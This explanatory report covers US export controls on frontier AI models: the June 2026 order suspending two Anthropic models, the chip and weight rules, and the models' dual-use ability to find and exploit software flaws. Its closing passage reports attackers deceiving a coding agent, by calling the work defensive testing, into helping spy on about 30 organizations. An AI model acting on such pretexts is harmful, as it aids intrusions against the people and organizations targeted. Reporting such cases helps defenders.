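# US export controls on frontier AI models and how allied governments respond

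## What export controls are and how people reach an AI model

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

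The department used an export control, which is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or sharing them with foreigners at home. Governments apply such controls mainly to weapons and dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. In AI, the United States had applied them almost entirely to chips. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the June order the first use of export controls against access to an AI model.

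### The statute, the regulations and the bureau

Several US laws restrict exports. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), an overview for Congress, lists the Arms Export Control Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the basis of most US sanctions) and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA, the Commerce Department's main authority over dual-use items, is the one that matters here.

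*Export Control Reform* (2019), the chapter of the United States Code that contains ECRA, requires the president to control exports of "items", a broad term that covers commodities, software and technology. "Technology" includes the information a person needs to develop, produce or use an item. The secretary of commerce carries out these controls on the president's behalf. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

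The EAR cover everything located in the United States, all US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain US technology or derive from it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that an item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a license. An exporter needs a license only if another rule requires one, and most ordinary goods leave the country without one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 faced no export restrictions before June 12, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

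A license requirement makes a transaction illegal until the government approves it. BIS can grant the license, refuse it, attach conditions, or later suspend or revoke it. Congress has said the government should generally decide within 30 days, but this is not binding. For a company selling one machine to one factory, the requirement means a delay. But a company that serves an enormous number of people over the internet, many of them foreign, can hardly apply for a license for each one, so the requirement works as a ban.

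BIS usually creates a license requirement through a public rule, such as one that adds an item to the Commerce Control List or a foreign company to the Entity List of restricted recipients. ECRA also allows the department to tell a single company "by specific notice" that it needs a license, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter. The letter binds the company at once, and the government does not publish it. Just Security noted that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and that public restrictions often followed. The June order was also an is-informed letter, but it was far broader than earlier ones.

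Congress attached a statement of policy to these powers, and several of its clauses bear on any control that affects allies. The government is to use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. Congress called controls that several countries apply together "most effective" and said that controls the United States applies alone to items widely available elsewhere are generally less effective. The purposes of the controls include keeping items out of military programs that threaten "the United States or its allies" and out of activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure, which could plausibly include AI-assisted hacking.

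### Exports that cross a border and exports that do not

Suppose a company in California has built a model. It holds the source code its engineers wrote and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it. The company's dealings with foreigners could fall under any of four terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | The company sends a file of weights to its office in Dublin |
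| Reexport | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | The Dublin office forwards the file to Tokyo |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The Dublin office gives the file to another Irish firm |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The company lets a Canadian engineer on a work visa read its source code in San Francisco |

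The deemed export is the least intuitive of these because nothing leaves the country. The law treats the disclosure as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a disclosure to the engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada. Under the law, technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing.

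Under US export controls, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident ("green card" holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee or a person with asylum. Tourists, students, researchers and diplomats in the United States without one of these statuses are foreign persons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations and companies not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States.

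This definition does not distinguish allies from rivals, so a British bank and a Chinese military laboratory are equally foreign. The ordinary EAR makes that distinction later, through license requirements that can apply to some destinations and not others. The June order at first exempted no destinations, and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

These terms fit files, blueprints and code. A person who types a question into a model and reads the reply receives neither the weights nor the source code, and lawyers dispute whether that exchange is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses this question.

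### Three ways to use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Who can cut off a user's access to it depends on how the user reaches it.

**Holding the weights.** Developers hold the weights of their own models, and anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can run such a model independently of its developer. No one can switch that copy off remotely. The developer can stop releasing new versions, and a government can outlaw further transfers or even use, but the copy keeps working until its holder complies. The EAR also exclude published software and information, which makes weights that anyone may download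 a poor target for an export control. However, a model of this size needs a lot of hardware, and a user who rents servers still depends on the company that owns them.

**Hosted access from the developer.** The model stays on servers that the developer controls, and the user sends requests and receives answers through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software do the same). The developer can cut off access in hours or less, and the government with authority over the developer is the one that can order it to. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the company to give 30 days' notice if it ends a contract for its own convenience. If it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, it may terminate at once, or suspend access and make only reasonable efforts to send written notice. It accepts no liability for what a customer loses through a suspension. Customers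 in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom sign with an Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, but the suspension clause is the same.

**Hosted access through a cloud company.** Many organizations use models through a cloud provider they already pay, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers them through its Bedrock service. The developer delivers the model to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that its own staff run. Developers have no access to those accounts, according to AWS's *Data protection* page for Bedrock. So when the letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off access. About four hours later, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the copy preserved on Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) page.

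Those regions included Europe. Three days earlier, Channy (2026) had announced Fable 5 on the AWS News Blog and listed two Bedrock locations for it, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. A European customer who kept every request in Sweden would still have lost the model at the same time as a customer in Virginia. Local hosting can determine where data is kept, but it gave no protection against this order. The cloud route also lets a second company cut off access, since AWS may suspend a customer's use of any model under the rules in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

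Developers most often release important models through hosted access. Of 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 45 were released through an API. The next most common form of release was weights that anyone may use, modify and share.

### When the developer says no, and when the government does

Most people could not use Mythos 5 even in the three days between its release on June 9 and the government's order, because Anthropic had restricted access itself. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. On the day of the release, AWS (2026) announced that only the small group of customers who already had the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, would get it. In September 2025, Anthropic had also barred companies under majority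 Chinese ownership from all its models, wherever they operated. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic blocks Chinese owned firms from using Claude models under new terms* reported that Anthropic's reasons included possible military use and the risk that such firms would train their own models on Claude's answers.

Both were developer restrictions, which rely on contracts and the company's control of its servers. The company sets the criteria and can choose to make an exception for a foreign bank or agency. A government restriction removes that discretion. After the June letter, Anthropic could not lawfully have kept providing Mythos 5 to even a trusted foreign customer without a license. Violations of ECRA carry civil and criminal penalties.

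Export controls and a developer's own limits on access are easy to confuse because they look alike from outside and can apply to the same model. If a European organization did not have Mythos 5 on June 11, the reason was Anthropic's release policy. On June 13 it would have needed a US license as well as Anthropic's consent. When both restrictions apply, lifting one does not give an organization access while the other still blocks it.

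### The public bodies

Four public bodies besides BIS appear repeatedly in these events, and only one, the EU AI Office, has legal power over AI developers. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The act lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and supports EU institutions and member states, and it needs a developer's consent to try a restricted model. Its talks with Anthropic began before the June order and continued through it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test frontier models, also depend on developers' cooperation for access before release. This is true of CAISI even though it is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, which can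 compel developers to cooperate.

Anthropic reported that UK AISI, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. This cooperation gave the British government knowledge of the model but no say over whether British users kept access to it. The EU AI Office can penalize a developer for breaking European rules, but it cannot cancel a US license requirement or make an American company offer a model in Europe.

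### How few countries build these models

Such orders matter to allies because few of them have a comparable model of their own. *Geopolitics of AI*, an October 2026 page by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. It puts the share of five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71% of the cumulative world total at the end of 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski give the United States and China a higher combined share, about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. The estimates may differ because they count different things. Epoch AI estimated where chips ended up, and American companies also control data centers abroad.

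Model counts show the same pattern. Stanford HAI attributed 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. The underlying list is hand-picked and includes models for historical significance or citations as well as for leading performance, so it is broader than the frontier. Even on this broader list, France, Canada and the United Kingdom had one model each.

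## Controls on chips and on model weights

US export controls on AI began with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and few companies can make such chips, so large sales are relatively easy to find and stop. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that extended the controls to model weights but put no new limits on foreigners who used a model through an app or an API. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply.

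### The chip controls of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license to send advanced computing chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS had concluded that the Chinese military and intelligence services could use such chips to design and test weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance. It believed that even small numbers of chips could help them, so it required licenses for small orders too.

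In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to more countries. It also began requiring a license for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Without this rule, a Chinese company could order chips through a subsidiary in a third country, as press reports said some had done. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which large-scale AI work depends on, and to more chipmaking equipment.

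These rules did little to limit how many chips other countries could buy. Officials spent 2024 studying whether large clusters of chips abroad, or copies of the best models stored there, could help China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in its last week in office. The rule required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world but exempted many buyers. It also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights.

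A closed model fell under 4E091 if training it took at least 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

BIS gave two main reasons for controlling weights so strictly. Anyone who has the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and a single leak could be permanent because the file is easy to copy. The rule also applied the EAR to weights produced abroad if a foreign company trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to US controls.

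BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because nobody would need to steal them. It deliberately did not restrict hosted access, arguing that foreigners could get the benefits of advanced models through apps and APIs while the weights stayed in secure places.

The rule divided the world into three groups.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights under 4E091 |
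|---|---|---|
| 18 allies | No license for companies based there, if they certified how they would use the chips | No license, if the recipient met security requirements |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | License required, normally refused | License required, normally refused |
| All other countries | License required for large orders, normally granted until the country reached its cap | License required, normally refused |

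Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could also store controlled weights at their own sites in the third group of countries, under the same security requirements.

Ten of the 18 allies were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The remaining 17 EU members were not on the list: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Countries not on the list faced the caps, or stricter limits if they were under a US arms embargo.

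This divided the EU's single market. A German company moving chips from Munich to a data center in Warsaw would have been reexporting them from a favored country to a capped one, even though Poland is a NATO ally. On January 13, 2025, the day the US government announced the rule, European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the restrictions on selected member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that unlimited sales to it were in the American interest.

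### How large the caps were

BIS measured the caps in "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Each capped country could receive chips totaling 790 million points from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, scores about 15,800 points, so the cap was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. The United States could double the cap for a country whose government gave it security assurances.

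Buyers could get chips outside this process in two ways. An individual buyer could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. A company that passed a security review could get a much larger allowance for each country where it operated, which did not count against the country's cap. This allowance rose from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS intended the allowance to keep such companies about a year behind the largest training clusters.

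Under the rule, cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a single approval to build data centers in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their computing power within this group and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

### What 10^26 operations means

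Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, which is realistic for an H100. The time needed to reach the threshold is:

- 20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second for the whole cluster
- 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The same cluster would need about 29 days to perform that many. A country that devoted its whole cap of 50,000 H100s to one training run could have reached 10^26 operations in about 58 days, so the caps alone would not have kept every model below the threshold. BIS was relying on the leading developers to train models far above it.

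Regulators chose computing power because they could measure it in advance. A developer sets a budget of operations before training begins, but often learns what a model can do only after training it. BIS called operations a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures. Belfield stated the assumption behind such thresholds, which is that more computing power would continue to drive much of the progress in AI. He said his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly.

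On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so 4E091 would not have covered those models' weights even if the government had enforced it.

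A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better methods halve the operations a model needs, the developer in the example finishes in about 72 days with 5 × 10^25 operations. The model is just as capable, but its weights are no longer controlled. The exemption for models behind the best open-weight model could make this worse, because it could only raise the effective threshold.

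BIS could have chosen a lower threshold, but that would have caught many models that were far from the frontier. A regulator would also have needed developers' help to apply any threshold. The rule let exporters classify their own models, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude had typically been too high.

Computing power matters despite the threshold's failure. Kaplan still called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chip controls can therefore slow a developer down, even though a count of training operations is a poor way to identify dangerous models.

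### A rule abandoned but not repealed

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Commission had made a similar complaint. The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The same day, it warned companies about letting Chinese developers train AI models on US chips.

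The press release could not legally repeal the Diffusion Rule, however. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still in effect. Commerce acknowledged that it had only begun repealing it. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

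GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026, a month before the order to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review treated classification 4E091 as unavailable to the government in June because BIS had rescinded the rule. According to GAO, the classification was still in the regulations, although nobody was enforcing it. It would still have suited the June order poorly, because BIS had written it to control copies of the weights and leave hosted access open. It also exempted foreign employees of American and allied companies, whom the June order covered.

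The Commerce Department did not formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule until late 2026. Gayed (2026) reported the repeal on December 2 in an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, along with an exemption for American companies in five countries. That exemption matches a chip rule that BIS issued in November, so the repeal was probably part of the same document.

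### The chip rules in late 2026

Exporters still need a license to send advanced chips to China, but refusal is no longer the default for every chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. The change did not cover more powerful chips. To qualify, a chip must be commercially available in the United States, and the exporter must meet security, testing and production criteria, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS can still refuse a license when these conditions are met.

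**Data centers that serve Chinese companies.** A Chinese developer that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

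Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day wait. Both could be right if data centers have extra time to comply, but the law firm is the better source on the rule as a whole.

**The Gulf states.** In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of two restricted country groups and into one whose members qualify for more license exceptions. The UAE government and approved companies can now receive certain advanced chips without a license. Other buyers in the country do not get this benefit, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains. BIS cited the country's defense partnership with the United States and its commitments to protect US technology. The July rule left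 Saudi Arabia and Qatar in one of the restricted groups, where they have long been. The November rule restored the license requirement for the restricted groups.

The November rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass chips on to others. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, though the exporter must report the sales. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a license for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one.

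For most allies in Europe and East Asia, the current rules are looser than the Diffusion Rule would have been. Poland has no cap, and a Polish company can generally buy the same chips as a German one without a license. The main limits concern China. A buyer with a Chinese parent company still needs a license, and the November rule now applies to data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

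### Stopping chips and cutting off access

A chip control affects what a country can build later. It stops new deliveries but does not switch off chips already installed. If the developer with 20,000 chips lost access to new ones, it could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations every 145 days until the hardware failed.

The damage would grow over time. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading AI systems grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a fixed stock of chips would provide a shrinking share of the computing power needed for a frontier training run. Better algorithms would offset part of that loss by getting more out of the same chips.

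Cutting off hosted access takes effect faster than chip controls and is easier to reverse. In June 2026, AWS customers lost the full use of both Anthropic models within hours, but they kept their own computers and could turn to another developer. Access to Fable 5 also returned quickly once the government lifted the controls, whereas a country that misses two years of chip deliveries cannot catch up so easily.

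Weights are harder to control after release than chips or hosted access, since no government can recall a copied file. This is why BIS planned in 2025 to refuse most licenses for weights but was willing to approve chip exports up to a cap.

Chip controls are also easier to evade. The United States took more than four years after the first chip controls to issue a rule on rented computing power abroad. By contrast, a single letter to one company stopped all hosted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

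The chip rules at least gave allies some warning and a chance to respond, unlike the order to Anthropic. BIS published the Diffusion Rule four months before most companies had to comply, invited comments and set out the caps for three years. European officials had time to object, and the US government dropped the rule before the caps took effect.

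## Models that can both repair and attack software

The June 2026 order covered two models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that this ability prompted the order. Software companies had been using an earlier model with the same ability since April to repair their own products, so the order kept the new models from foreign defenders as well as attackers.

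### Why one skill serves both sides

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow. Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, found one in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The discovery also allowed the people who maintain wolfSSL to fix the flaw.

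A criminal who wants to attack a program and a maintainer who wants to repair it both have to find the flaw first. The criminal then needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw, while the maintainer needs a patch. When someone asks a model to look for flaws in a program, no one can tell from the request alone whether it came from a criminal or a maintainer.

Even the ability to write exploits helps defenders. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which saves maintainers from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives this as part of the reason Mythos Preview raised relatively few false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security services, also found that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, and this helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first.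 Removing this ability from a model would therefore make it less useful for defense too.

### From discovery to installation

A flaw remains dangerous on a computer until the owner installs a fix, and several people usually have to act before that can happen.

| Stage | What helps the defender | What helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A company can scan its code before releasing it | Anyone can scan open-source code, and one usable flaw may be enough |
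| Checking | A model can demonstrate that a flaw is real | An attacker does not have to convince anyone else |
| Report | The finder can keep the details private | Someone else may find the same flaw and exploit it in the meantime |
| Patch | A model can draft the fix | Maintainers have to test the fix and may have many others waiting |
| Installation | Automatic updates spread the fix quickly | The published patch can show where the flaw was, and many users update late |

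By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it. If the maintainers release a patch sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch, so users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention but aims for 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the maintainers do not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator.

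Suppose a maintainer releases a patch for a software flaw on March 15, and whoever found the flaw publishes the details around April 29. A bank that installs the patch in early April is safe by then, but a hospital that updates its systems every January runs the flawed version for another eight months. A model that writes exploits quickly increases the hospital's risk of attack during that time.

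AI models sometimes help defenders act before attackers do. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine, that only attackers had known about. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the maintainers patched it before anyone exploited it.

### How capable Claude Mythos Preview was

In March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reported how well public models could attack a simulated company network. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of the attack, with nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. But no public model completed the whole attack, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC found the models' activity noisy and fairly easy to detect.

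UK AISI then tested Mythos Preview on a similar task, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from a first survey to full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also set expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete such exercises before April 2025.

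The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

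These first results understated the capabilities of the version Anthropic's partners had. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI identifies this as the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some earlier comparisons used a weaker internal version, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

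In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Two models are too few to show whether this is a new trend or a single jump.

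Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on June 11, the day before the Commerce Department's order. It combined about 15 benchmarks into one index, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI had no good benchmark for this skill, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organizations, such as Microsoft and Google, had published. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations may have found more flaws partly because they were searching much harder.

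Evidence also suggested that earlier models could find many of the same flaws. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Only one of the five flaws it reported proved real, and its severity was low. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its main advantages over earlier models were probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity.

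Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at carrying out a whole attack. On CyScenarioBench, which tests this ability, it completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is open to the public. Other models soon overtook it. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 tasks on this benchmark with its safeguards off, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

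### Who could use the model

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. In May, it said that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. When it released Fable 5 in June, it relied on safety classifiers to block dangerous requests.

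Anthropic itself restricted access under Glasswing, so it could admit foreign companies without a US license. Most of the partners whose results it publicized were American, including Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco.

On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

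The new members were based in more than 15 countries, but Anthropic did not say how many were outside the United States. If the United States was one of those countries, at least 15 of the 150 were foreign, and possibly many more. ENISA was still in talks with Anthropic when the US order arrived ten days later.

Anthropic predicted that, despite its restriction, many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic intended Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The benefit to defenders depends on how many flaws they fixed as well as how many they found.

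### How many flaws defenders found and fixed

Glasswing's partners searched their own code, while Anthropic separately scanned open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. In October, Anthropic raised its count to at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April through July. The figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, The Hacker News reported.

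Companies can fix their own code quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product that uses a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed their speed largely to not having to wait for volunteers.

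Open-source maintainers have been much slower. The May figures below come from Anthropic and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces figures from the company's public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) published the November figures on that public dashboard. Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with finding the 23,019 possible flaws in the May figures, but the November figures also cover other Claude models.

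| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much work. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this figure presumably leaves out the many still unpatched.

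The first reason was much weaker by November. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22 were then more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for these flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known fix. Some of the reports were probably wrong, though, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 flaws to maintainers without having them independently checked.

Anthropic had not reported most of the flaws to maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94% of them real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 after this review. It sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers. Anthropic said human reviewers were the main constraint on reporting. It counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

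The model also tended to overrate the severity of the flaws it found. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. On either count, maintainers had fixed a small share of the flaws. VulnCheck also traced the discovery of 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time. VulnCheck favors the first explanation,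 but its count cannot show which is correct.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic withholds the details of most flaws. It argues that publishing them would put users at risk until they have installed patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the program "a fantastic PR move" and objected that the public had to take Anthropic's word for its results. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which goes further than Epoch AI's conclusion that the size of Mythos's advantage was unclear.

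### Attacks that used AI

The best-documented attack predates Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Anthropic's commercial coding agent to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers falsely told the model that it was doing defensive security testing.

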